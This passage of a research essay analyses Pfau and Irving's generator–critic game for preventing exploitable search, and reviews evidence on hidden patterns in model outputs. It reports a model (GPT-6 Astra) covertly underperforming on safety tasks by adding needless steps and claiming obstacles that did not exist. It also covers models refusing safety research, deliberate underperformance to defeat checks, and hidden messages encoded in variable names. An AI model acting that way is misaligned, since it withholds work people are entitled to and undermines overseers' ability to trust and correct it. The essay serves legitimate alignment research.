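For every such change, the policy's average under the new reward is at least its original average minus the penalty. Because the exponential grows faster as Δ rises than it shrinks as Δ falls, the adversary has to offset each decrease in reward with larger or more numerous increases. The table applies the inequality, with a uniform reference and β = 1, to four programs, one of which contains a security weakness that the new reward reflects.

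| Change to the weak program's reward | Change to each of the other three | Sum | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.9 | 0.98 | yes |
| −1 | 0 | 1.43 | no |
| −1.5 | +100 | 1.12 | no |
| +1 | 0 | 0.84 | yes |

The second row is the situation developers fear, in which one version does harm and the others are as good as they seemed. It falls outside the set of protected rewards, no matter how small the harm is. The third row also shows that no protected reward lowers an answer's score by more than (1/β) ln(1/π₀(a)), which is 1.39 here.

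A short extra step gives a usable bound for unbalanced harm. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change how policies compare, so one can add just enough to satisfy the inequality and subtract it again at the end. The average harm is then at most

(1/β)·KL(π‖π₀) + (1/β) ln Σ π₀(a) exp(β·harm(a)).

If the weak program does harm of 1, the second term is 0.36. A uniform generator has an average harm of 0.25, within the bound. A generator that gives the weak program 70% of the time has an average harm of 0.70, and its bound is 0.45 + 0.36, about 0.80. If the weak program's harm is 100 and β shrinks to match, both the average harm and the bound are 100 times larger. A small KL divergence therefore keeps a model's average harm close to its reference's, but this offers little protection if the reference often does harm or if even one bad answer is unacceptable.

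The choice of reference matters a great deal for language models. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard last step of training on human feedback as maximising reward minus a KL penalty, where the reference is usually the model as it stood before that step. If that earlier model gave the weak program 70% of the time, copying that behaviour incurs no penalty, and no reward that the penalty protects against lowers the weak program's score by more than ln(1/0.7), about 0.36. Only a uniform reference over acceptable answers pushes towards the critic's equilibrium, and specifying that reference requires knowing which answers are acceptable.

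Exploitable search also differs from these theorems in who holds the hidden goal. The theorems concern how well a policy with no aim of its own scores after somebody else changes the reward. In exploitable search, the model holds the secret reward and the developer is harmed, so the theorems apply only once that harm is expressed as a lower reward, as in the harm bound. They describe what follows if training reaches a spread-out policy, but they do not show that a model with a side objective would let training produce one.

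### When the adversary picks the data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) keeps the goal fixed and lets the adversary choose which data the model faces. Ordinary training minimises the average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) over the training data. DRO minimises the average loss on the worst distribution in a chosen set 𝒬:

min_θ max_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_{z∼Q}[ℓ(θ; z)],

where θ stands for the network's weights, z for an example and ℓ for the loss on it. The set 𝒬 plays the part that the set of rewards played before.

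Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a version called group DRO. They divided the training data into known groups and let the adversary choose any mixture of them. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the worst mixture is always the single group with the highest loss. Their algorithm does not jump straight to that group, because jumping can make training unstable. It keeps a weight for each group and repeats two steps:

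1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(step size × that group's loss), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, counting each group in proportion to its weight.

With two groups, losses of 1 and 3, equal weights and a step size of 0.5, the multipliers are e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 and e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, so the new weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. If the losses did not change, the next round would give about 0.12 and 0.88. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the method converges when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), but a neural network's loss is not convex. The adversary is just a list of weights, much simpler than a second network, and it added less than 5% to the running time.

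### What the 2019 experiments found

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues had tried the idea on language models shortly before, in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019). They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. A model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on other Yelp reviews. When they trained on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news, perplexity on reviews rose to 43, because ordinary training favours the more common text.

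An automatic method sorted the training sentences into ten topics, and the adversary could raise any topic's share up to a fixed multiple of its share in the training data. At a multiple of five, a topic with 10% of the data could take up to 50% of the adversary's mixture. Training against this adversary cut perplexity on Yelp by 5.5 points, about half of the increase caused by adding news to the training data. It also cut perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

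When Oren and colleagues let the adversary pick arbitrary sentences instead of topics, perplexity went above 80, because the worst sentences were garbled ones that no real person would write. Using the raw loss also weakened the result, because the adversary concentrated on news, which is harder to predict than restaurant reviews. They fixed this by subtracting an estimate of each topic's difficulty, so that the model was penalised only for loss it could have avoided. Pfau and Irving's requirement that the critic write a comparable alternative serves a similar purpose.

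Sagawa and colleagues ran into a different problem with larger networks. Their Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land, so a network can learn to judge by the background. CelebA contains celebrity faces, few of them blond men, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that agree, contradict each other or do neither. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst-performing group.

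| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Standard, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Both kinds of network, when trained to convergence, fitted nearly every training example, including the rare ones. This left no high-loss group for the adversary to emphasise, so robust training changed little on two of the three datasets. Stopping early left some training errors, so the adversary had high-loss groups to emphasise. A strong penalty on large network weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets. Average accuracy on new examples was only 1 to 3 points lower than with standard training that stopped early.

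The generator's game could have the same problem. If the generator learned to randomise on every training input, the critic would have nothing to punish, no matter what the generator did on inputs outside training.

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with the simpler method of showing the network equally many examples from each group. On MultiNLI, accuracy on the worst group was 64.8% with this method, 77.7% with group DRO and 66.4% with standard training. They proved that, for losses like those of neural networks, there may be no fixed weighting of the data that produces the robust solution. Similarly, training against a critic that never changed its classifier might not produce a robust generator.

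### Robust preference training, 2025 and 2026

Later work carried DRO into the stage at which developers train language models on human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers in which a person or a scoring model has preferred one, written y⁺, to the other, y⁻. It computes a margin

m = k·[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))],

where k is a fixed scale and π₀ is again the reference, and it minimises ln(1 + e^(−m)). The margin measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer.

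Xu and colleagues replaced the average loss over pairs with the worst-case loss over distributions close to the training data. They measured closeness in two ways: KL divergence, which allows existing pairs to be reweighted, and Wasserstein distance, which also allows pairs to move to nearby ones. For a simplified class of models, they proved that the error in the learned parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. They judged that alternating updates between model and adversary would be unstable and impractical for large language models, so they approximated the worst-case loss instead.

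The measured gains are modest. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) compares win rates on a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO won 72.9% of comparisons, the Wasserstein version 74.2% and the KL version 75.4%, each with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. A different method with no robust component won 75.0%.

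Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argued that earlier methods were too cautious and needed too much computation because their adversaries could change everything about the data. Kim and Verma's adversary can change only the preferences. Training against it is equivalent to DPO with a penalty on overconfidence where the evidence for a preference is weak.

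*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) works out how such caution affects the margin. The ordinary DPO loss always falls as the margin m rises. If an adversary may reverse up to a fraction ρ of the verdicts, the loss gains a term ρ·max(m, 0), and the best margin becomes finite, at ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) for ρ below one half. At ρ = 0.05 it is ln 19, about 2.9. With k = 1, the model should raise the odds of the preferred answer over the other to 19 times their level in the reference. At ρ = 0.5 or above, the best margin is zero and the verdict has no influence. Reversing a verdict changes the goal rather than the data, so this part of the method works like the KL penalty, leaving some probability on both answers when the goal is in doubt.

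The full method, TPO, also lets the adversary alter the prompts slightly and reweight groups of examples. Jian and Yang tested it on models of half a billion and one billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial ones, using data that differed from the training set in all three ways at once. On the smaller model, TPO predicted preferences in the worst group with 79.9% accuracy, against 76.4% for DPO and 78.8% for Xu and colleagues' Wasserstein method. On the larger one, DPO reached 82.6% and the Wasserstein method 81.2%, so training against an adversary that makes the wrong kind of changes can evidently be worse than training without one.

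### Where one guarantee says nothing about the other

Robustness to altered goals and robustness to altered data have the same mathematical form. In both, a player minimises the worst case over a set chosen beforehand, and the guarantee holds only within that set. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says of DPO that "robustness to represented shifts is not universal alignment". It adds that preference labels can be systematically wrong, and reweighting wrong labels does not correct them.

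Only robustness to altered goals calls for random choices on each input. Suppose a generator always gives every customer a program with a security weakness. The program passes all the tests, so the visible loss is zero in every group, and a data adversary cannot raise it by giving some groups more weight. The generator is therefore optimal under distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), but the critic wins every round against it.

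The KL theorem allows the reward to change but assumes that the requests stay the same, so a generator that randomises perfectly can still fail when the mix of requests changes. Suppose a generator randomises perfectly over the programs it knows how to write. It passes the tests on 95% of requests in English, which make up 99% of the traffic, and on 20% of the rest, which are in Welsh. Its overall pass rate is 94.25%. If half the requests were in Welsh, the rate would fall to 57.5%, and no amount of randomness over its answers would prevent that.

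A developer could combine the two by using the generator's failures against the critic as the loss in group DRO. A generator that pursues its own aim on only 1% of inputs barely changes its average win rate. But it would win no rounds on those inputs against a critic that had learned this pattern, so a data adversary that could isolate them would soon give them most of the weight. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would work only if the developer's groups separated those inputs from the rest. If the generator chose inputs that looked ordinary, every group's average would stay almost unchanged. Letting the adversary pick individual inputs would avoid the need for groups, but similar freedom led Oren and colleagues' adversary to garbled sentences.

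## Limiting the critic to properties that a short prompt can describe

The critic in Pfau and Irving's basic game has too much freedom, like the adversary that picked garbled sentences for Oren and colleagues. It can use any classifier, so it can penalise the generator for habits that don't matter to anyone. Pfau and Irving therefore suggest limiting the critic to a much smaller set of classifiers, each defined by a short prompt. This may make the game easier to learn, and it changes what the generator learns to randomise.

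### The problem with variable names

Suppose a program has ten variables, each with 100 possible names, and either checks its input or skips the check. Skipping it leaves a security weakness that the tests miss. There are 100¹⁰ ways to choose the names, so 2 × 10²⁰ programs pass the tests.

An entropy bonus mostly rewards variety in the names. A generator that picks names at random but always skips the check has an entropy of 10 × ln 100, about 46.1. Randomising the check as well would add only ln 2, about 0.7. *Unexploitable search* raises this problem for entropy measured over tokens, where a model that has not reached the optimum can raise its entropy by varying names without becoming safer. Pfau and Irving also expect the exact optimum to be unreachable in most cases.

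A critic with unrestricted classifiers has the same problem. With 2 × 10²⁰ equally good programs, no training run would let it distinguish a uniform generator from one that always skips the check.

Theoretical computer science has a standard way to remove such freedom, but it fails here too. The developer picks a random hash function, which turns any text into k random-looking bits, and accepts only answers whose bits are all zero, about one in 2ᵏ. The developer raises k until the reward drops, which indicates how many good answers there were. With k = 20, about 190 trillion of the programs would still qualify, and half of them would skip the check. As AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, points out, the model can reword its preferred answer until the hash is all zeros. Leaving one program would take a k of about 67, and finding that program would take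 around 10²⁰ attempts. Pfau and Irving think k could reach the thousands in practice.

AISI adds that a model might underperform on purpose. The reward would then drop early, and the developer would stop at a k that was too small. AISI lists how to restrict the answers "in the relevant direction" as an open question, and the short prompts are meant to do this.

### How a prompt becomes a classifier

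In the narrowed game, the critic chooses a prompt. A base model (a language model trained only to predict text) computes the probability of the generator's answer with and without the prompt. The classifier flags the answer if the prompt lowers its probability. The prompt therefore describes the answers the critic accepts, even though Pfau and Irving's label, "evil", refers to the flagged answers.

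Suppose the prompt is "Check all input before using it", and the generator's program skips the check. The program's log-probability, the sum of the natural logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, is −120 without the prompt and −123 with it. The prompt makes the program e³, or about 20, times less likely, so the classifier flags it. The critic then writes a version with the check, and the prompt raises its log-probability from −125 to −119. The classifier accepts this version, and the critic wins if this version also passes the tests. The classifier uses only the change in log-probability, so it doesn't matter that the critic's version was less likely than the generator's without the prompt.

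No prompt can flag every possible answer. The probabilities of all texts add up to 1 with or without the prompt, so if some fall, others must rise. But the answers that become more likely may all be bad, and a critic that picks such a prompt loses because there is no comparable alternative.

Using prompts as classifiers is practical because the two models never exchange messages. If the critic instead read the answer and argued in words about whether it is evil, developers would have to train both models over several turns of dialogue, which is difficult.

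The test is also crude because it sums over every token. Suppose the prompt lowers the log-probability of the line that skips the check by 3, but raises that of the other 1,000 tokens by an average of 0.004 each. The total rises by 1, and the classifier accepts a program it should have flagged. Pfau and Irving do not say how they would handle this noise.

A base model may also fail to recognise a subtle harm. A weak cryptographic constant can look just as random as a strong one, so a prompt that asks for secure constants might not change the probability of the weak one. Pfau replied in the comments that the classifiers need not recognise harm, because they can work indirectly by forcing the generator to spread its answers. Suppose eight software packages would do the job equally well, one has an unknown weakness, and each program uses exactly one package. If the critic has eight prompts,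 each naming one package, the generator does best by using each package 12.5% of the time. A generator that had always used the weak package would then use it much less, and nobody would have to know which one it was.

### Counting the critic's choices

If answers are 1,024 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰²⁴ possible answers, a number with 4,812 digits. The basic game allows a separate classifier for each. Limiting the critic to ten-token prompts leaves it about 10⁴⁷ choices, most of them gibberish.

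Ten is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024. If prompts keep to that length as answers grow, then doubling the length of the answers adds one token to the prompt. The number of prompts grows 50,000-fold, while the number of answers is squared. For answers of length L and a vocabulary of V tokens, the critic has

V^(log₂ L) = L^(log₂ V)

prompts, against V^L possible answers. The number of prompts is polynomial in L, because L appears as the base and the exponent stays fixed at about 15.6. The number of answers is exponential.

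A smaller set of classifiers also raises the value of the game. A prompt is usable if it accepts at least one answer that scores as well as the generator's. With c usable prompts, the generator can pick one at random and write a good answer that the prompt accepts, winning at least 1/c of rounds. The value is therefore at least one over a polynomial, whereas in the basic game it is 1/n, and n may be exponential. A lower bound of one in 10⁴⁷ is not useful by itself, but the actual value can be far higher because one answer may satisfy a great many prompts.

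In the example with variable names, suppose the critic has two prompts, one asking for the input check and one asking for a program without it. A generator that always skips the check now wins no rounds against its worst opponent, and one that skips it half the time wins 50%. A few dozen rounds are enough to tell the two generators apart.

Pfau and Irving claim an "exponential speed up" in convergence over entropy penalties on tokens, provided that prompts of logarithmic length can describe every property relevant to safety. The counting is sound, but the speed-up depends on assumptions that nobody has tested:

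- **Short descriptions exist.** Pfau and Irving give no derivation of the logarithmic length. One consideration in its favour is that it takes log₂ L bits to point to one place in an answer of length L, so a description of a flaw at one or two places need not grow faster than that. A property spread over the whole answer may have no short description.
- **Fewer classifiers mean faster training.** An algorithm that keeps a weight for every classifier, as group DRO does for every group, clearly gains. A critic that is itself a neural network keeps no such list, and its training time depends on how easily it can find a good prompt.
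- **Near-optimal play is good enough.** One participant in the comments guessed that everything turns on how far from optimal a trained model may be. That participant thought an argument for quick convergence would probably need some view of which outputs are dangerous.

Some theory supports the idea that a small set of relevant moves can speed up learning in a huge game. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) considers games in which each player has a small, unknown set of moves that consistently earn more than the rest. It gives algorithms that converge rapidly to an equilibrium among those moves, and that still do nearly as well as the best fixed move if no such set exists. The critic may not have such a set of prompts, because a prompt earns a lot while the generator has the habit it targets and much less once the generator has dropped that habit.

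Narrowing the classifiers also gives up some protection against hidden messages. If no short prompt describes a particular pattern of variable names, the generator can choose the names freely, and a reader who knows the code could decode them. Ten names with 100 options each carry about 66 bits, so 1,000 programs could carry roughly 8,000 characters of hidden text. Pfau and Irving set aside the goal of blocking hidden messages before they define the game, and the narrowed version does not appear to achieve it.

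### Randomising over objectives instead of answers

When the critic uses prompts as classifiers, the generator no longer has to give every good answer equally often. Suppose four programs pass the tests and the critic has three prompts, which ask for a program without a library, a program with comments and a program on one line.

| Program | No library | Comments | One line | Uniform play | Best play |
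|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | 25% | 50% |

If the generator chooses uniformly among the programs, it satisfies the no-library and comments prompts half the time each, but the one-line prompt only a quarter of the time. A critic that always chooses the one-line prompt therefore limits its win rate to 25%. If the generator instead chooses program 3 or 4 with equal probability, it wins half the time whichever prompt the critic chooses. It can't guarantee more, because no program wins more than half the time against a critic that chooses the one-line and no-library prompts with equal probability.

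Programs 1 and 2 drop out of the best play against the three prompts, although nothing is wrong with them, because program 4 has every property of theirs that the prompts can detect. If program 1 had 1,000 more copies that differed only in their variable names, uniform play would produce some copy of program 1 more than 99% of the time and the one-line program about 0.1% of the time, but the best play against the three prompts would not change.

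So the generator randomises how well it does on each of the critic's objectives. This resembles the wording of UK AISI's call for research on randomising performance over side objectives. The guarantee is a lower bound on how often the generator satisfies each prompt, so it limits a harm only if satisfying some prompt, or some combination of prompts, rules out that harm.

In this example the generator only has to flip a fair coin, but current models do not do this reliably without help. Foster measured how much an opponent could gain in matching pennies by learning a model's habits from half of its replies and playing against the other half. The gains ranged from 16% of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, against Gemini 3.8 Flash, to 56%, against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. A 24% gain, which Foster measured against Gemma 4, would raise a critic's win rate from 50% at equilibrium to 62%. When the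 models had a tool that supplies random numbers, the gains ranged from slightly below zero to 14%.

### When the critic can ask for harm

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the main objection in the comments on *Unexploitable search*. If the critic's set contains classifiers that detect harm, it will also contain their negations, and the critic has an incentive to use them.

Suppose one prompt accepts only programs with the input check, another accepts only programs without it, and both kinds of program pass the tests. A generator that always includes the check wins every round against the first prompt and loses every round against the second. If it includes the check with probability q, its guaranteed win rate is the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is largest at q = ½. Training would therefore push a generator that always behaved well to skip the check half the time. Greenblatt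 saw no way to get from there to a generator that almost never does harm.

If a short prompt can describe a property, another short prompt can probably describe its negation. For example, asking for a careless program takes no more words than asking for a careful one. If a base model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, an answer's probability without a prompt would be a weighted average of its probabilities given the prompt and given the prompt's negation. Whenever one of these was below the average, the other would be above it, so the classifiers based on the two prompts would be exact opposites.

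Pfau first replied that, since the generator should sample in proportion to reward, one that always behaved well would already be close to equilibrium. That holds for the basic game if good answers vastly outnumber bad ones. If 990 acceptable programs include the check and ten skip it, uniform play includes it 99% of the time. Greenblatt correctly answered that restricting the classifiers was meant to avoid this kind of optimum. Against the two prompts, the number of programs that match each one makes no difference, and the share with the check falls from 99% to 50%.

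Pfau then agreed that the restricted game is significantly different, but doubted that negations matter much, because the critic does better with finer classifiers, which accept fewer answers. Suppose the program can also follow any of nine approaches, each with or without the check, and the critic has a prompt for each approach. No program follows two approaches, so the critic can hold the generator to 1/9 by picking one of these nine prompts at random. At equilibrium, the critic never uses the prompts about the check.

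The generator still has to satisfy each of those two prompts at least 1/9 of the time, or the critic would switch to that prompt. In general, if the value of the game is v, the share of answers that skip the check must lie between v and 1 − v.

| Critic's prompts | Value of the game | Share that skips the check under best play |
|---|---|---|
| With the check, without the check | 1/2 | 50% |
| The same plus nine approaches | 1/9 | 11% to 89% |
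| The same plus 99 approaches | 1/99 | 1% to 99% |

Pfau's reply weakens the objection, since a well-behaved generator now has to skip the check only 11% of the time, or 1% with 99 approaches. But the same change lets a misaligned generator skip it 89% of the time, or 99% with 99 approaches, without losing anything. Pfau expected a critic to hold a misaligned generator to about v on any one side objective, if the generator's possible side objectives are hard to satisfy together. This condition holds for the eight packages, where using one rules out the others, but not for the input check, which the generator can skip under every approach.

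Pfau also argued that harmful properties differ from their negations, because an answer can avoid many harms at once but cannot contain many without losing visible reward. Suppose there are ten kinds of weakness, and a program passes the tests with one of them but fails with two or more. A program with no weaknesses satisfies all ten prompts that ask for the absence of a weakness, while a passing program satisfies at most one of the ten that ask for a weakness.

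This asymmetry seems to work against Pfau's conclusion. The critic's best strategy is to use prompts that are hard to satisfy together, so it picks one of the ten weakness prompts at random. A program with no weakness loses every round, and a program with one weakness wins a tenth of them. The generator's best strategy is to put exactly one weakness in every program, using each kind 10% of the time. A misaligned generator trying to insert one particular weakness could do so in only 10% of programs instead of all of them, but every program would have some weakness. Adding 1,000 prompts for incompatible harmless approaches would lower the share of programs that must have a weakness to 1%, but would let the misaligned generator insert its chosen weakness in 99.1% of programs.

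A developer could forbid prompts that ask for harm. But Greenblatt argued that a developer who knows which properties go with harmless answers should reward those properties directly, without a critic. He prefers to penalise the model for departing from how a human would continue its answer. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of his ideas, also describes this approach. The game is still useful when the developer has no view on which option is safer, as with the eight packages.

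### Three levels of goal

Pfau's last reply separated three things that a developer might want from the game. Each needs a stronger assumption about the prompts than the one before.

| Goal | What the generator must do | What must be true of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No collapse onto one answer | Cover almost all the reasonable options | Satisfying almost every prompt now and then is enough |
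| Low correlation across side objectives | Avoid serving the same side objective again and again | Spreading the answers over all the harmful properties is enough |
| Low total harm | Rarely serve any harmful side objective | Many prompts accept no harmful answer at all |

Pfau thinks the first two goals are not too hard to reach, because few answers can satisfy many prompts at once. In one example, the generator is asked to improve a red-teaming algorithm (a program that searches for a model's failures), and each prompt requires the answer to draw on a particular paper. If 1,000 papers are relevant and an answer can use five, the generator's best strategy is to use each paper in 0.5% of answers. A researcher who asked 200 such questions would expect any given paper to come up once. This would stop a model from always leaving out an inconvenient result, a behavior close to the research sabotage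 that motivated the proposal, but it would not make the model explain the result well.

For low correlation, Pfau adds that an answer serving many side objectives at once should be clearly bad, so the visible reward or an audit would catch it. Whether the goal is worth reaching depends on the attack. Suppose an attacker needs the same chosen weakness in three separate programs. If each program has one of ten weaknesses at random, the chance is one in 1,000, whereas an unconstrained misaligned generator could arrange it every time. But if any weakness in any program is enough, the randomised generator is as dangerous as the misaligned one, and far more dangerous than a generator that wrote clean programs before training.

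Pfau calls the assumption behind low total harm very strong and doubts that it holds when the harms are backdoors in code and the classifiers are prompts, conceding that this is essentially Greenblatt's point. The doubt seems justified, because code can have most of the properties a short prompt can ask for, such as a particular approach, style or library, and still contain a backdoor. A prompt could rule out every backdoor only if the base model could recognise them all.

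## Evidence that outputs carry hidden patterns and that searchers can find them

The critic is useful only if a generator's free choices follow patterns and the critic can find them. The evidence on both points comes from experiments designed for other purposes. Models clearly leave patterns in choices that look arbitrary. How often a searcher finds them varies widely and depends on what the searcher is allowed to do to the model.

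### Preferences that pass through meaningless data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Researchers give a teacher model a bias and have it generate data that seem unrelated to the bias. A student model trained on the data can then acquire the bias. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the data look innocuous both to people and to other language models.

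*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeats the experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A teacher that preferred cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them preferred cats far more strongly than the original model or the controls did. Prompts about random numbers passed on the preference best, followed by gibberish and then medical questions. This ordering would be expected if the preference travels in arbitrary choices, since a medical answer leaves less room for them than a list of numbers.

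*Subliminal Steering* notes that the effect does not appear for every bias, model or training set-up. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that it is usually absent when training can change all of the student's weights, and often strong under low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added parameters. More training data also strengthened the effect.

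A developer could in principle test for hidden patterns by training a copy of the generator on the generator's own answers and then checking the copy for odd preferences. But whether the copy picks up such preferences depends on the training method, so finding none would be weak evidence that the answers contain no hidden patterns.

### Secrets that leak into stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested short stories, which leave the writer many free choices. They gave a model a secret word and asked it to write a story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. They used 15 words, including "violin", "patience" and "bracket". A second copy of the model then read two stories and picked the one written with a given secret word, where guessing would succeed half the time. In a separate test, the reader saw one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word.

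No story contained its secret word, but most revealed it through setting and imagery. One model whose word was "violin" described a slender stringed instrument of glowing wood. The table gives the share of correct picks under two instructions and the number of words the reader named outright under the milder one.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid everything associated with it | Words named, out of 30 |
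|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

A score far below 50% reveals the secret as reliably as one far above it. Claude Opus 4.6, trying to hide "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds off in his car. A reader who looks for patience picks the other story, and one who knows to reverse the guess gets it right. For GPT-5.4, reversing the guesses raises accuracy from 8.8% to 91.2%. If errors fall evenly on both stories, each guess yields about 0.57 bits when the model is told to hide the secret, compared with about 0.02 bits under the milder instruction.

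Short jokes leaked nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, and an answer that never varies cannot carry information. The same limit applies to Aaronson's watermark. Five-paragraph essays leaked from Llama 4 (71%) but hardly at all from the other models. Leakage also rose with model size, from nothing in the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to 84% in the 70-billion version.

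Detection also depends on which model reads the text, so a weak critic would miss patterns that a stronger one would catch. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly between DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, while DeepSeek chose correctly between its own stories 78% of the time. On Opus's stories, DeepSeek scored 67% and Opus scored 78%.

These experiments are easier for the searcher than the game would be. The secret was in the prompt, where a critic with the generator's full input would read it, and in the main test the reader knew which word to look for. When readers had to come up with the word themselves, they succeeded in 45 of 210 trials. A side objective in a model's weights would not appear in the prompt, and the critic would not know in advance what to look for.

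### Worse work on safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed that on safety work Astra added needless preliminary steps, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project on model sabotage stalled for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the study at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, and IT之家 gives further figures in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

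OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks that used the same code and differed only in variable names, function names, comments and documentation. These made one task look like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable. OpenAI used a hidden checklist to measure how much of each task Astra finished. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap. OpenAI then removed groups of runs to see which produced the difference.

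| Runs counted | Gap between the two framings |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 points |
| Also leaving out runs whose reasoning shows a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also leaving out runs whose reasoning shows even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The doubts are associated with most of the gap, although Astra rarely wrote that it had decided to do less. OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, but it doesn't rule out motives that never appear in the written reasoning. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

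This behaviour is related to exploitable search but is not an instance of it, because in exploitable search the harmful answer scores as well as the harmless one. Astra's unfinished items lower its score on a checklist that the developer already has, so a reward for finished work would penalise the behaviour without any critic. However, the gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and in certain tests one of the training graders favoured quiet withholding over both open refusal and full completion. OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause. If it was, the fault lay in the reward, and the game would not have fixed it, because the critic's alternative has to score well by that same reward.

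Comparing many matched tasks exposed the behaviour, which OpenAI's monitors did not flag as misalignment in most of the sessions that first worried staff. The signal was much weaker in everyday use, where Astra's private reasoning showed a decision to silently withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. Telling those two rates apart reliably takes roughly 14,000 requests of each kind, and a searcher without access to the reasoning could not count such cases at all.

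### A search that found no sabotage

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for deliberate sabotage and found none. Each model acted as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, while another language model played the user and the computer system. One possible task was to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some scenarios that model was the assistant itself.

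An automatic grader flagged a small share of the runs. People reviewed a subset of these and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the model had given reasonable grounds for a choice that was not the best one. The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often openly refused to do safety research. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 36.3% of cases, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues concede that a model might sabotage only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

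The two findings are compatible. OpenAI's earlier model had no gap either, and Astra is newer than all four models that UK AISI tested. The methods also differ, since Souly and colleagues looked for sabotage inside individual runs and did not compare scores on matched tasks. Their result is decent evidence against blatant sabotage by those models, but much weaker evidence about exploitable search. In that case, a single run would show only a defensible choice that happened not to be the best, which is what the reviewers saw.

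Such patterns can arise without any hidden aim. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that research by AI agents will contain related errors because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. They also argue that optimising for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. A critic could be useful against such errors even if no model ever schemed. However, Bowkis and colleagues argue from general considerations and do not measure how strongly the errors are correlated.

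### Putting a difference into words

In the narrowed game, the critic has to express the generator's habit as a short prompt. The closest research with a track record asks a model to describe how two collections of text differ. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-3 with samples from each collection and had it complete a sentence about how they differed. A second model checked the proposed descriptions against a larger sample and ranked them. On 54 tasks, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced a description close to the human one 7% of the time. Fine-tuning and ranking raised that to 61%, and the 175-billion-parameter version reached 76%.

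The follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), used about 17,000 texts per comparison and told the model the user's goal. Stating the goal made the model's descriptions correct 12% more often on one benchmark and relevant 31% more often on another. The system proposed descriptions from one half of the texts and checked them on the other half. A critic would also need to check its findings on separate texts, because if it tried 1,000 prompts on a generator with no habits, about 50 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

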